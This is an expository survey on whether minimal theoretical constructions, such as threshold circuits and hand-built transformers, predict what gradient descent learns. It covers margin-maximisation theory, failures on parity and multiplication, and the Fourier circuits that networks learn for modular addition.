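# Do the most efficient constructions of a computation predict the circuits that neural networks learn?

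## What "optimal" means and what a construction could predict

Theorists can often prove how small or shallow a neural network can be while still computing a given function, and can often write down the weights of such a network. Do these results predict what gradient descent, the standard training method, produces for the same function?

A neural network is a function built from simple units, called neurons, and determined by adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. Neurons that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer, and a network's depth is the number of layers between input and output.

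A single neuron can compute the logical function AND. If x and y are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(x + y − 1) equals 1 when both are 1, and 0 in the other three cases. This is an example of a construction, a network whose weights someone has chosen, by hand or in a proof, to compute a stated function. Its counterpart is a lower bound, a proof that no network below a certain size or depth can compute the function.

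Much of the theory is about threshold gates, which are older and cruder than ReLU neurons. A threshold gate outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a set threshold, and 0 otherwise. For AND, the sum is x + y and the threshold is 2. A network of these gates is a threshold circuit, whose size is the number of gates and whose depth is the number of layers. TC0 is the class of functions that threshold circuits can compute with constant depth and a number of gates that grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input. Two ReLU neurons can replace a threshold gate that has whole-number weights and binary inputs, because for a whole-number sum s and threshold k, ReLU(s − k + 1) − ReLU(s − k) is 1 when s is at least k and 0 otherwise.

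Language models and several of the networks in later sections are transformers. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, such as words or digits, and holds a vector of numbers, its activations, at each position. Attention moves information between positions. Each position computes a matching score with every position it can attend to. A function called the softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the position receives the weighted average of vectors computed at those positions. A layer usually runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, then applies a small feed-forward network to each position separately. The attention and feed-forward steps each add their output to the vector already at the position, which is called a residual connection.

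### Five measures that can disagree

Whether a network is optimal depends on the measure, and five recur in this literature. Circuit complexity theorists count gates, or the neurons that stand in for them, and layers. Reducing one often increases the other, since a shallow circuit may need far more gates than a deep one. Storage is measured in parameters or in the bits needed to write them down, and a network with few neurons but very precise weights does badly when measured in bits. Learning theorists measure the size of the weights, usually by their Euclidean norm ‖θ‖ (the square root of the sum of their squares), and the margin. Engineers, who fix the size of a network in advance, want the lowest loss, or average error, that the size allows.

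The margin on one example is the gap between the network's score for the right answer and its highest score for a wrong one. With two classes and a single output, it is the output multiplied by the correct label, +1 or −1. The margin on a dataset is the smallest margin on any of its examples. Multiplying every weight in an L-layer ReLU network without biases by a positive constant c multiplies the output, and therefore the margin, by c^L without changing any classification. Networks whose output scales this way are called homogeneous. (A network with biases only in the first layer is also homogeneous, because those biases are equivalent to weights on an extra input that is always 1.) A fair comparison therefore uses the normalised margin, which is the margin divided by ‖θ‖^L. Maximising the normalised margin is equivalent to finding the smallest weights that reach a margin of 1.

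*On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) gives a two-point dataset on which these measures favor different networks. The points are (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both in the positive class, and the network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons without biases. One neuron can give both points a margin of exactly 1 if it ignores the first coordinate and has an input weight of 2 on the second and an output weight of 2. These weights have to be large because the second coordinate is small. Two neurons, each aligned with one of the points, can achieve the same margins with much smaller weights overall.

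| | One neuron | Two neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero weights | 2 | 6 |
| Squared norm at margin 1 | 8 | 3.9 |
| Normalised margin | 0.125 | 0.26 |
| Average exponential loss at squared norm 8 | 0.37 | 0.13 |

The one-neuron network has fewer neurons and parameters, but the two-neuron network has a smaller norm, a larger margin and a lower loss. Adding more neurons brings no further improvement here, but *Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proves that widening an architecture never lowers the largest normalised margin it can reach. So even if training maximises the margin, that is no reason to expect it to use few neurons.

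Loss also depends on how often each input occurs, but the circuit measures do not. Suppose x and y are each 1 on one input in a hundred, independently. A network that always outputs 0 then has a mean squared error of one in ten thousand on AND, even though it does not compute AND by a circuit theorist's standard.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) found the same dependence in small trained networks. Each network was trained to compress a list of numbers, x, into fewer dimensions and then recover it, by computing ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Each number stood for a feature, meaning a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. With 20 features and 5 dimensions, and with every feature active most of the time, the network kept the 5 most important features at right angles to one another and dropped the rest. As the features became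 sparser, so that only a few were active on any one input, the network represented more than 5, at first by placing features in opposed pairs along one line. Representing more features than there are neurons or dimensions is called superposition. It causes some interference, because one active feature looks like slight activity in others, but sparse features are rarely active together, and a ReLU with a negative bias can remove small amounts of interference. The best network changed with the frequency of the inputs, even though the architecture and the target function stayed the same.

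### What training minimises

Gradient descent starts from random weights, works out how the loss would change with each weight, and moves all of them a small step in the direction that lowers it, over and over. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, write the usual objective for a classifier as

L(θ) = average cross-entropy + α · ½‖θ‖².

Cross-entropy is low when the network gives the right answer a much higher score, or logit, than the alternatives. The other term, weight decay, penalizes large weights with strength α. The formula doesn't include the number of neurons, layers or bits, which the engineer sets before training starts. Leaving a neuron idle lowers the loss only by reducing the weight penalty.

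Theory and training come closest when "optimal" means having the smallest weight norm. Varma and colleagues call a circuit inside a network efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. They used this idea to explain grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and generalises only after much further training. A circuit that memorises needs more weight for nearly every example added, while a circuit that computes the general rule does not. Above some critical dataset size, the general rule therefore needs less weight than memorising, and weight decay shifts the network towards it. From this they predicted two behaviours that nobody had reported. A network that already generalises should return to memorising if training continues on a dataset well below the critical size, and a network trained near the critical size should be able to end with middling accuracy.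 They observed both in experiments, where one network near the critical size settled at 83% on test data. The smallest norm can thus predict which of two algorithms a network uses. But the prediction depends on the training set as well as the function, and on a small enough dataset the smallest-norm solution is a lookup table.

Wei and colleagues prove that, for homogeneous networks, when α is close to 0 the global minimum of the loss has the largest normalised margin the architecture allows. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) uses a result of this kind to treat the maximum-margin network as a proxy for the trained one, in cases that include modular addition.

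But gradient descent need not reach the global minimum. If a very wide network starts from large random weights and has no weight decay, its neurons barely change, and training amounts to fitting a linear classifier on random features. Wei and colleagues built a classification task with d input coordinates, only two of which carry signal. Four ReLU neurons can solve it, one for each sign of each informative coordinate. The global optimum of the loss with weight decay learns the task from a number of examples proportional to d, whereas the classifier on random features needs on the order of d². A compact construction may therefore be optimal under the loss, while the starting weights keep training from reaching it.

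### The margin theorem and its gaps

Even without weight decay, training does not pick at random among the networks that fit the data. Theorists call the tendency of a training method towards some of these solutions its implicit bias. The central result is due to Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*. It assumes a homogeneous network, a loss with an exponential tail such as cross-entropy, and separable data, in the sense that at some moment the training loss drops low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly. From then on the loss tends to 0, the weights grow without limit, and a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases. Any direction in which the weights settle is a stationary point (in the jargon, a KKT point) of this problem:

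minimise ½‖θ‖², subject to a margin of at least 1 on every training example.

The mechanism is easiest to see with the exponential loss, which sums e^(−margin) over the examples. Once every margin is positive, scaling up the weights lowers the loss, and the example with the smallest margin increasingly dominates the sum. At a given norm, the direction with the largest normalised margin therefore has approximately the lowest loss. For ReLU networks, the proof covers gradient flow, an idealisation of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The proof for ordinary gradient descent requires a smooth network.

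A stationary point can still be a poor solution. At such a point, no small change to the weights reduces their norm to first order while keeping the margins, but this can also be true of a saddle point. On the two-point dataset above, Vardi and colleagues consider a network with two neurons. One starts out active on both points, with a positive output weight, and the other starts out inactive on both. The inactive neuron receives no gradient and never changes. The active one grows, and the weights move towards the one-neuron solution with squared norm 8, although arbitrarily small changes to that solution would lower the norm. Training ends with the fewest neurons here only because the other neuron was inactive from the start. If the initial directions are uniformly random, this start occurs in about six runs in a thousand. Moving the two points towards opposite directions can make the excess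 norm arbitrarily large, but it also makes the bad start rarer.

The same paper also shows that the limit is a global optimum in fully connected linear networks. In two-layer ReLU networks without shared weights, the limit is a local optimum, provided that no neuron's input is exactly 0 on any training example.

A training run of ordinary length may also stop far from the limit that the theorem describes. The norm grows only like (log t)^(1/L), and when Lyu and Li trained image classifiers on handwritten digits at a constant learning rate, the normalised margin was still rising slowly after 10,000 passes through the data.

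The margin that training favours also depends on the optimiser. Engineers train most transformers with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately, or with its variant AdamW. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) proves that Adam leads to stationary points of a different margin problem, in which the size of the largest single weight replaces the Euclidean norm. For Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices, the norm is the largest factor by which any of the matrices can stretch a vector. The proofs assume a decaying learning rate and weights that settle in direction. Gronich and Vardi also trained two-layer networks to tell even from odd on 2,048 handwritten digits. Gradient descent reached the largest Euclidean margin, Adam and its simpler relative Signum reached the largest margins relative to the biggest weight,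 and Muon reached the largest margin in its own norm. The pattern also held for ReLU networks, where the proof needs an extra condition that those runs appeared to violate.

The meaning of weight decay changes in a similar way. According to *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (2024), AdamW can converge only to stationary points of the loss under a cap on the size of the largest weight. Such a cap doesn't favor setting small weights to zero, so it gives no advantage to a construction whose merit is that most of its weights are zero. This may be one reason a trained network turns out dense.

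*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the margin result to networks that are only nearly homogeneous, including some with residual connections, provided that training first brings the loss below a stricter threshold. More generally, researchers do not yet know whether deep networks minimise any precise notion of complexity. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists this as an open problem, with candidates including circuit complexity, weight norm and Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that computes the function).

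### Three strengths of prediction

A construction could predict how the resources a network needs grow with the task, which algorithm the trained network uses, or which weights it has. Each of these predictions is stronger than the one before it and needs different evidence.

A prediction about resources can be tested by training networks of many sizes on increasingly hard versions of the task, recording the smallest size that succeeds, and checking whether that size grows as the theorem predicts. No network can beat a valid lower bound, so a trained network that respects one reveals nothing about training unless it succeeds at or near the bound. A trained network may also seem to beat the bound, because the proof typically requires the right output on every input, while the experiment requires only a low average error.

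Accuracy doesn't show which algorithm a network uses, because two networks can give the same output for every input but compute it differently. Testing whether a network uses a construction's algorithm therefore requires examining its activations. If the construction computes an intermediate quantity, the activations should contain that quantity, and changing it there should change the output as the construction implies. Mistakes on unusual inputs also help identify the algorithm, because different algorithms fail on different inputs.

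A construction shouldn't be expected to match a trained network's exact weights, because different weights can compute the same function. Renumbering the neurons in a layer leaves the function unchanged, as does multiplying the weights and bias into a ReLU neuron by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. For example, the AND neuron with an outgoing weight of 1 has a squared norm of 4. Reducing its incoming weights and bias to 0.76 in magnitude and raising its outgoing weight to 1.32 preserves the function but lowers the squared norm to 3.46. Weight decay on all four numbers would push a trained network toward these values, which nobody would choose when writing the construction by hand. A fair test allows for such symmetries and repeats the comparison over many random starts. If the trained networks differ from one another, no single construction can match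 them all, so a prediction about weights depends on universality, the hypothesis that separately trained networks learn the same features and circuits.

A construction can succeed at one strength of prediction and fail at the next. It may give the right growth rate with an algorithm that trained networks never use, or the right algorithm with weights that look nothing like the trained ones.

Predicting circuits would be useful in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to work out the algorithms inside trained networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into splitting a network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. The splitting is still crude. When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million candidate features, the model's language-modelling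 loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Proposals also tend to come late. A small transformer that had learned modular addition used a Fourier transform, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect. A construction that correctly predicted the algorithm would supply the proposal before anyone examined the network, along with the intermediate quantities to look for and perhaps the layer to look in. Even a bound would help, and Sharkey and colleagues hope that theory will provide limits on how many features a model can learn.

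## Parity and multiplication: small circuits that training often misses

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. Changing any one bit changes the parity, so a network must use every bit to compute it. Parity is a good first case for comparing constructions with learned circuits because theorists know small circuits for it and researchers have been training networks on it for forty years.

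### Two threshold circuits for parity

A single threshold gate cannot compute parity even for two bits. Each weight would have to reach a positive threshold on its own, while the two together fell short of it. Two layers are enough, however. Write s for the number of ones among n bits, and let the first layer have n gates, where gate Lₖ outputs 1 when s is at least k. The output gate has a threshold of 1 and reads the alternating sum

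L₁ − L₂ + L₃ − L₄ + … ± Lₙ.

A network can compute the parity of n bits with n threshold gates and an output gate. Gate i outputs 1 if the input contains at least i ones, and the output gate adds the odd-numbered gates and subtracts the even-numbered ones. The sum is 1 when the number of ones is odd and 0 when it is even. For example, if a 15-bit input has 13 ones, 13 of the 15 gates output 1. Seven of these contribute +1 and six contribute −1, so the sum is 1. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, credit the construction to Rumelhart and colleagues, who also showed in 1986 that a randomly initialised network can learn parity for strings of a fixed length.

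The other circuit finds the binary digits of s one at a time, highest first. For n = 15 it has four gates:

- g₈ = 1 if s ≥ 8
- g₄ = 1 if s − 8g₈ ≥ 4
- g₂ = 1 if s − 8g₈ − 4g₄ ≥ 2
- g₁ = 1 if s − 8g₈ − 4g₄ − 2g₂ ≥ 1

The last digit is the parity, so the circuit needs no separate output gate. With 13 ones, g₈ is 1 and leaves 5, g₄ is 1 and leaves 1, g₂ is 0, and g₁ is 1, which gives 1101, or 13 in binary. In general the circuit needs log₂(n + 1) gates, rounded up, and the same number of layers, because each gate depends on the outputs of all the earlier ones.

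| | Depth two, n = 15 | Digit by digit, n = 15 | Depth two, n = 1,023 | Digit by digit, n = 1,023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates, with output | 16 | 4 | 1,024 | 10 |
| Layers | 2 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Wires | 240 | 66 | 1,047,552 | 10,275 |
| Largest weight | 1 | 8 | 1 | 512 |

### How far these circuits are from the minimum

A circuit of fixed depth d with only AND, OR and NOT gates needs at least exp(c·n^(1/(d−1))) gates to compute the parity of n bits, where c depends on d. *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of this classical result. Circuits with threshold gates don't need exponentially many gates, and the depth-two circuit above puts parity in TC0.

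The depth-two circuit uses close to the fewest wires possible. Paturi and Saks proved in *On Threshold Circuits for Parity* that, with weights of at most polynomial size, the number of wires at depth two must grow almost as fast as n². Deeper circuits can use fewer wires, but at any fixed depth the number still grows faster than n. According to Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks (1997), in *Size–Depth Tradeoffs for Threshold Circuits*, a circuit of depth d needs at least n^(1 + cθ^(−d)) wires, where c > 0 and θ ≤ 3 are constants. Known circuits match this bound up to the choice of constants.

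The minimum number of gates is harder to determine. Each first-layer gate divides the inputs with a hyperplane, and flipping one bit moves the input along an edge of the n-dimensional cube. If no gate's hyperplane cuts that edge, the later layers receive the same values at both ends, even though the parities differ. A strictly layered threshold circuit for parity, of any depth, therefore needs enough first-layer gates to cut every edge. *Slicing the hypercube is not easy* (Yehuda and Yehudayoff, 2021) raised the lower bound on that number from √n to n^0.51. *Improved lower bound for hypercube edge slicing* (Sauermann and Xu, 2025) raised it to n^(13/19), or about n^0.68, up to logarithmic factors. The true number is conjectured to be proportional to n, but this was still unproven in February 2026, when *Improved Upper Bounds for Slicing the Hypercube* (Soiffer, Itty and colleagues, 2026)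 lowered the upper bound from about 5n/6 hyperplanes to about 4n/5, partly with search programs written by a language model. The digit-by-digit circuit can use so few gates only because its later gates read the input bits again.

All of these bounds assume threshold gates, and most also assume that the circuit is right on every input, but neither assumption fits a trained network very well. *Super-Linear Gate and Super-Quadratic Wire Lower Bounds* (2015) proves that a depth-two circuit that is right on 99% of inputs needs only on the order of √n gates. In a random string, s nearly always differs from n/2 by at most a few multiples of √n, so the circuit can leave out the gates for very low and very high counts. For n = 1,023, about 80 gates would be enough, instead of 1,023.

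Networks whose neurons output real numbers can also be smaller than the threshold bounds allow. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) gives a depth-three parity network whose number of wires is proportional to n. It uses sigmoid neurons, whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1. One neuron computes a squashed average of all the bits, and the neurons in the next layer read only that number. A ReLU network can do something similar, since one neuron can hold s. The expression s − 2·ReLU(s − 8) folds the range from 0 to 16 onto the range from 0 to 8 without changing the parity. Folding again at 4, 2 and 1 leaves the answer, with two neurons per layer. A trained network that used fewer neurons than the threshold bounds allow would therefore not contradict those bounds.

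### Learning the parity of unknown bits

Much of the work on training uses a variant called sparse parity, in which the label is the parity of k of the n bits and the network has to learn which k. If the data contain no errors, about n random examples are usually enough to identify the bits by solving linear equations modulo 2. But gradient descent works with averages over the data, known only up to some error. Theorists call such methods statistical-query algorithms.

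The argument for why such methods struggle is short. Write each bit as +1 or −1, so that the parity of a set S of bits is their product, χ_S(x). For a network f with squared loss ½(f − χ_S)², the gradient with respect to a weight w is

E[f · ∂f/∂w] − E[χ_S · ∂f/∂w].

Only the term on the right depends on S. Over uniformly random inputs, the parities of different sets are uncorrelated, so the squared correlations between ∂f/∂w and these parities sum to at most E[(∂f/∂w)²]. Their average is therefore at most E[(∂f/∂w)²] divided by the number of candidate sets. With n = 50, there are 19,600 candidate sets for k = 3 and about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ for k = 25. For a typical set with k = 25, the informative part of the gradient is less than a ten-millionth of the gradient's overall scale, which is too small to distinguish from the noise of sampling the data.

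Networks do learn sparse parities when k is small, in about the time this argument implies. Barak and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found that a variety of architectures succeed after roughly n^O(k) steps, which is close to the statistical-query limit. Their analysis shows that training makes steady progress rather than searching at random, even though accuracy stays flat for a long time and then jumps. The gradient for a first-layer neuron's weight on bit i is proportional to the average of χ_S(x) · xᵢ · σ′, where σ′ is the slope of the neuron's nonlinearity at its current input. If i belongs to S, the two copies of xᵢ cancel, and the average is the correlation of σ′ with the parity of k − 1 bits. Otherwise it is the correlation of σ′ with the parity of k + 1 bits, which tends to be smaller. The weights on the relevant bits therefore grow slightly faster, long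 before the effect is visible in the loss.

*A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) studies networks that grok sparse parity. Early in training, a dense subnetwork that generalises poorly determines the output. A small group of neurons then grows rapidly in norm while the rest slowly shrink, and the resulting sparse subnetwork determines the output when the network begins to generalise. A wide network can thus come to rely on a small circuit even though the loss does not penalise the number of neurons, much as Varma and colleagues' account of efficient circuits would suggest.

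A later theoretical paper, *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024), analyses a one-layer transformer that generates a chain of intermediate parities, computing each from earlier tokens. The transformer then only has to learn which positions to combine at each step, which is much easier than finding all k bits at once.

Transformers also struggle when the task is the parity of the whole string. The counting argument doesn't explain this difficulty, because there is only one candidate set and so nothing to search for.

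### A transformer built by hand

Chiang and Cholak wrote down a transformer that computes the parity of strings of any length. It has two layers, two attention heads per layer and nine numbers per position. The answer ends up at a marker token in position 0. The input has n tokens, including the marker, and k of them are ones. Each position i starts with its bit, the fraction i/n, and a number that is +1 at even positions and −1 at odd ones.

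In the first layer, one head attends equally to every position, so it computes the fractions k/n and 1/n. Three ReLU neurons at each position then compute

[max(0, k − i − 1) − 2·max(0, k − i) + max(0, k − i + 1)] / n,

which is 1/n at position k and 0 everywhere else. This marks position k, and the only remaining question is whether that position is odd or even. In the second layer, one head leans towards odd positions and the other towards even ones, and they read the mark with opposite signs. For even n, the result is (−1)^(k+1) · 2 tanh(c)/n², where c sets how strongly the heads lean. It is positive exactly when k is odd.

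The network was right on every test string, at lengths of up to 1,000, but its margins were tiny. With n = 1,000 and c = 1, it gives the right answer a probability of about 0.5000004. Layer normalisation, which divides the vector at each position by its standard deviation, can amplify this margin to any desired confidence, but only if the small constant ε that programmers add to the divisor is exactly 0, which it never is in practice.

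No one-layer transformer can compute parity. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, proved this using average sensitivity, the number of input bits that change the output when flipped, averaged over all inputs. For inputs of n bits, parity has average sensitivity n, while that of a one-layer transformer grows no faster than √n, up to logarithmic factors. They also built a four-layer transformer for parity that needs neither layer normalisation nor position encodings that depend on the length of the input. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) had already removed the dependence on length with three layers.

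To help training find their solution, Chiang and Cholak gave the network the same position encodings and the same numbers of layers and heads, with somewhat wider vectors. They trained it with Adam, but neither it nor the many variants they tried learned parity.

They then took the construction and varied a single weight, the one that feeds the bits into the average k/n. Its correct value is 1, and the loss oscillated rapidly as the weight moved away from it. This happens because a weight of 1 + δ makes the first layer mark position k(1 + δ) instead of k. With 500 ones, an error of 0.2% moves the mark to the neighbouring position, which has the opposite parity. Gradient descent would have to start very close to 1 to converge to it.

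### Sensitive functions need sharp minima

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) proves that any transformer computing parity, however it is constructed, has that fragility once inputs are long enough. Attention averages over n positions, so changing one bit usually moves the activations by on the order of 1/n. To reverse the output in response, the network needs either larger weights as n grows or layer normalisation that divides by a standard deviation close to 0. A small random change to the weights usually destroys this precise amplification.

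The theorem measures this by how much the output changes when a small random vector is added to all the weights. For a transformer that outputs +1 or −1 and whose width is more than 12 times its depth, the expected squared change on very long inputs is at least the average sensitivity divided by n, minus a term that shrinks exponentially with the width. For parity, this lower bound is close to 1, the error of a network that always outputs 0. The bound holds however small the perturbation is, if the inputs are long enough. Majority, the function that checks whether most of the bits are ones, has an average sensitivity of only about √n, so its bound approaches 0 as n grows.

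Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on parity, majority and two easier functions at lengths from 4 to 30, with ten random starts for each combination, and kept only the runs that fit the function. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, while for the other functions it was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose. In 39 successful runs on 25 bits, sharpness jumped when the loss fell to 0. So transformers can learn parity on short strings of a fixed length, but the range of weights that compute it narrows as the strings get longer.

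Weight decay didn't steer the network away from fragile solutions in these runs. It reduced the norm of the weights after the loss had fallen, but the amplification in layer normalisation rose exponentially to compensate, so a small norm didn't imply a robust solution.

The theory also explains why a scratchpad makes parity easy, an exception that bounds on size and depth don't account for. The network writes down the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, so each step depends only on the previous answer and one new bit. With this scratchpad, sharpness stayed low even at lengths of around 300. Researchers already knew that the scratchpad makes parity easy, so the theory explains this after the fact, but the low sharpness was a new measurement.

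The proof covers only transformers in which every position can attend to every other, and only in the limit of long inputs. It describes the shape of the loss rather than the path that training takes through it. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) develops the idea further, linking functions that depend on many bits jointly to larger weights and greater curvature. The feed-forward layer has to approximate a function of the count that repeatedly rises and falls, and such a function bends sharply.

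### Multiplying four-digit numbers

Integer multiplication is also in TC0. The school method reduces it to adding shifted copies of one number, and constant-depth threshold circuits can add all the copies at once. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) points out that multiplication's sensitivity, like parity's, grows linearly with input length.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a transformer with two layers and four heads per layer, from scratch, to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers. The 80,800 training examples were written with the lowest digits first, and the model had to output the product without intermediate steps. It got about 1% of the products right, on both the training data and new problems, and extending training to 60 passes through the data didn't help. About 81% of the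 individual digits were correct. A model with 12 layers and 8 heads did no better. These are small models trained on one narrow task, so the result doesn't show what frontier models can do.

The same two-layer architecture reached 100% accuracy when the researchers changed the training. They started with examples that included the written intermediate steps, then removed eight tokens of those steps after each pass through the data until only the question and the answer remained. The architecture can therefore represent a solution, even though ordinary training didn't reach one.

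To see what the failing model lacked, Bai and colleagues worked out what each digit of the product requires. If aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the lowest, then digit k depends on

ĉₖ = (sum of all products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + (carry from digit k − 1).

Each digit is the remainder when ĉₖ is divided by 10, and the quotient is the next carry. For 12 × 34, the values of ĉₖ are 8, 1·4 + 2·3 = 10, and 1·3 + 1 = 4, which gives 408. In a longer product, the middle digits use the most digit pairs.

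In the successful network, first-layer heads attend to one pair of digits at a time and store information about their product at various earlier positions. Second-layer heads then collect the stored products needed to compute the current digit. A linear readout could recover ĉₖ from this network's activations far more accurately than from the failing model's. The failing model quickly learned the first two digits and the last one, and later the third, but its loss on the other four never fell.

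Bai and colleagues then went back to ordinary training, but attached a linear readout to two of the second-layer heads and penalised its squared error in predicting ĉₖ. The two-layer model reached 99% accuracy without any written working. Its attention pattern was similar but not identical to that of the earlier successful model, and one of its heads attended to all the required digits at once.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes the explanation, arguing that the distant connections come from writing the numbers in a line. When the input is a two-dimensional grid built from the products of the digits, multiplication needs only repeated local steps, and a model with 321 parameters is enough. Building the grid does part of the multiplication before the network starts, so this isn't a like-for-like comparison, but it shows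 that the size of the best solution depends strongly on the form of the input.

### What these failures count against

Parity and multiplication are strong evidence that size and depth alone don't predict which circuits networks learn. Computing the parity of three bits takes at most four gates, however many other bits the input contains. But when the input grows from 10 bits to 1,000, the number of possible three-bit sets rises from 120 to about 166 million, and training slows accordingly. Chiang and Cholak's transformer for parity has the fewest layers possible, but training a matching architecture never came close to that solution.

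On multiplication, the same architecture reached 1% or 99% accuracy depending on whether training included an additional signal, so no measure based only on the function and the architecture can predict both results. The lowest possible loss is also a poor predictor, because weights with a much lower loss existed and training did not find them. These results do not test Lyu and Li's margin theorem. It applies only after a network has fitted its training data, and the network that failed at multiplication never did.

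Predictions that take the training method into account did much better. The statistical-query argument gives roughly the right number of steps for sparse parity, and average sensitivity correctly predicts that parity is harder than majority for transformers to learn. Both predict how hard training will be by estimating the resources required, but those resources are training time or weight precision instead of gates.

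There is less evidence about the algorithm. The quantity ĉₖ from the school method appeared in the network that learned to multiply, but the written working in its early training data had included running totals, so training had already favoured that method. In the other successful model, ĉₖ was an explicit training target. The parity construction is hard to learn and fails to predict the learned weights because it works only at weight values that training is very unlikely to reach.

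## Modular addition: the Fourier solution

Small networks learn modular addition reliably, and theorists can derive much of the structure of the trained weights. The sum a + b mod n is the remainder when a + b is divided by n. For example, with n = 7, 5 + 4 = 9 leaves a remainder of 2. The inputs and the answer are whole numbers from 0 to n − 1. When n = 2, the task is to compute the parity of two bits.

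Three ReLU neurons are enough for any n. Write s for a + b, which is never more than 2n − 2. Two of the neurons act as a threshold gate for s ≥ n, so the answer is

r = ReLU(s) − n·ReLU(s − n + 1) + n·ReLU(s − n).

If the output layer gives each candidate c a logit of 2rc − c², the logit is highest at c = r, by a margin of at least 1. This network is tiny but needs large weights. For n = 113, the weights along one path from input to output multiply to 25,312. None of the trained networks analyzed in the work below computes the sum this way.

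They use angles instead. Place the number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/n, where k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding two angles then adds the numbers, and full turns drop out, as they do on a clock. To score a candidate c, the network computes

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n),

which is 1 for the right answer and, if n is prime, less than 1 for every other. Frequencies k and n − k give the same cosine, so an odd n has (n − 1)/2 different frequencies. For 5 + 4 mod 7 there are three:

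| Frequencies used | c = 2 (right) | c = 1 or 3 | c = 0 or 4 | c = 5 or 6 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.38 |
| k = 2 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| k = 3 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.38 |
| k = 1 and 2, added | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | 1.60 |
| All three, added | 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.50 |

Any single frequency is enough to give the correct answer the highest score, but only by a small margin. The wrong answers that score nearly as high differ from one frequency to the next, so adding frequencies widens this margin faster than it raises the top score.

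### The algorithm in a trained transformer

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave the first detailed account of this algorithm in a trained network, in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for n = 113, with strong weight decay. The network soon memorised its training pairs, and after about 10,000 passes through them it also answered nearly all the others correctly.

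The trained network adds in three steps, with w short for 2πk/n:

1. The embedding, a learned vector for each number, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) at a few frequencies.
2. The attention and feed-forward layers multiply these, following the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and its counterpart for the sine.
3. The output weights for each candidate c combine the two results into cos(w(a + b − c)) and add up the frequencies.

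The main network used only five of the 56 available frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in its logits. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the logits with that sum, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the part the sum left out was mostly noise. Deleting the five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while deleting all the others slightly improved performance.

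Measurements during training also showed that the Fourier circuit formed gradually, while test accuracy was still poor. Accuracy then rose suddenly when weight decay removed what remained of the memorised answers.

### Clock and pizza

A similar network can use the same circles differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two transformers on n = 59. The one with ordinary attention used the algorithm above, which they call the clock. The other had constant attention, which gives the two inputs fixed weights regardless of their values, and it used a different algorithm that they call the pizza.

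The pizza algorithm starts by averaging the points for a and b. Their midpoint lies inside the circle, at

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The line from the centre through this point depends only on a + b, so all pairs with the same sum share a line, and the slices around these lines give the algorithm its name. The later layers turn the midpoint into a logit of

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

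The first factor, which the clock's logit lacks, makes the pizza unreliable when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre even though their sums are 8 and 10. Using several frequencies solves the problem, because numbers opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the pizza network's embedding, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, the pizza network reached 91.4% and the clock network reached 100%.

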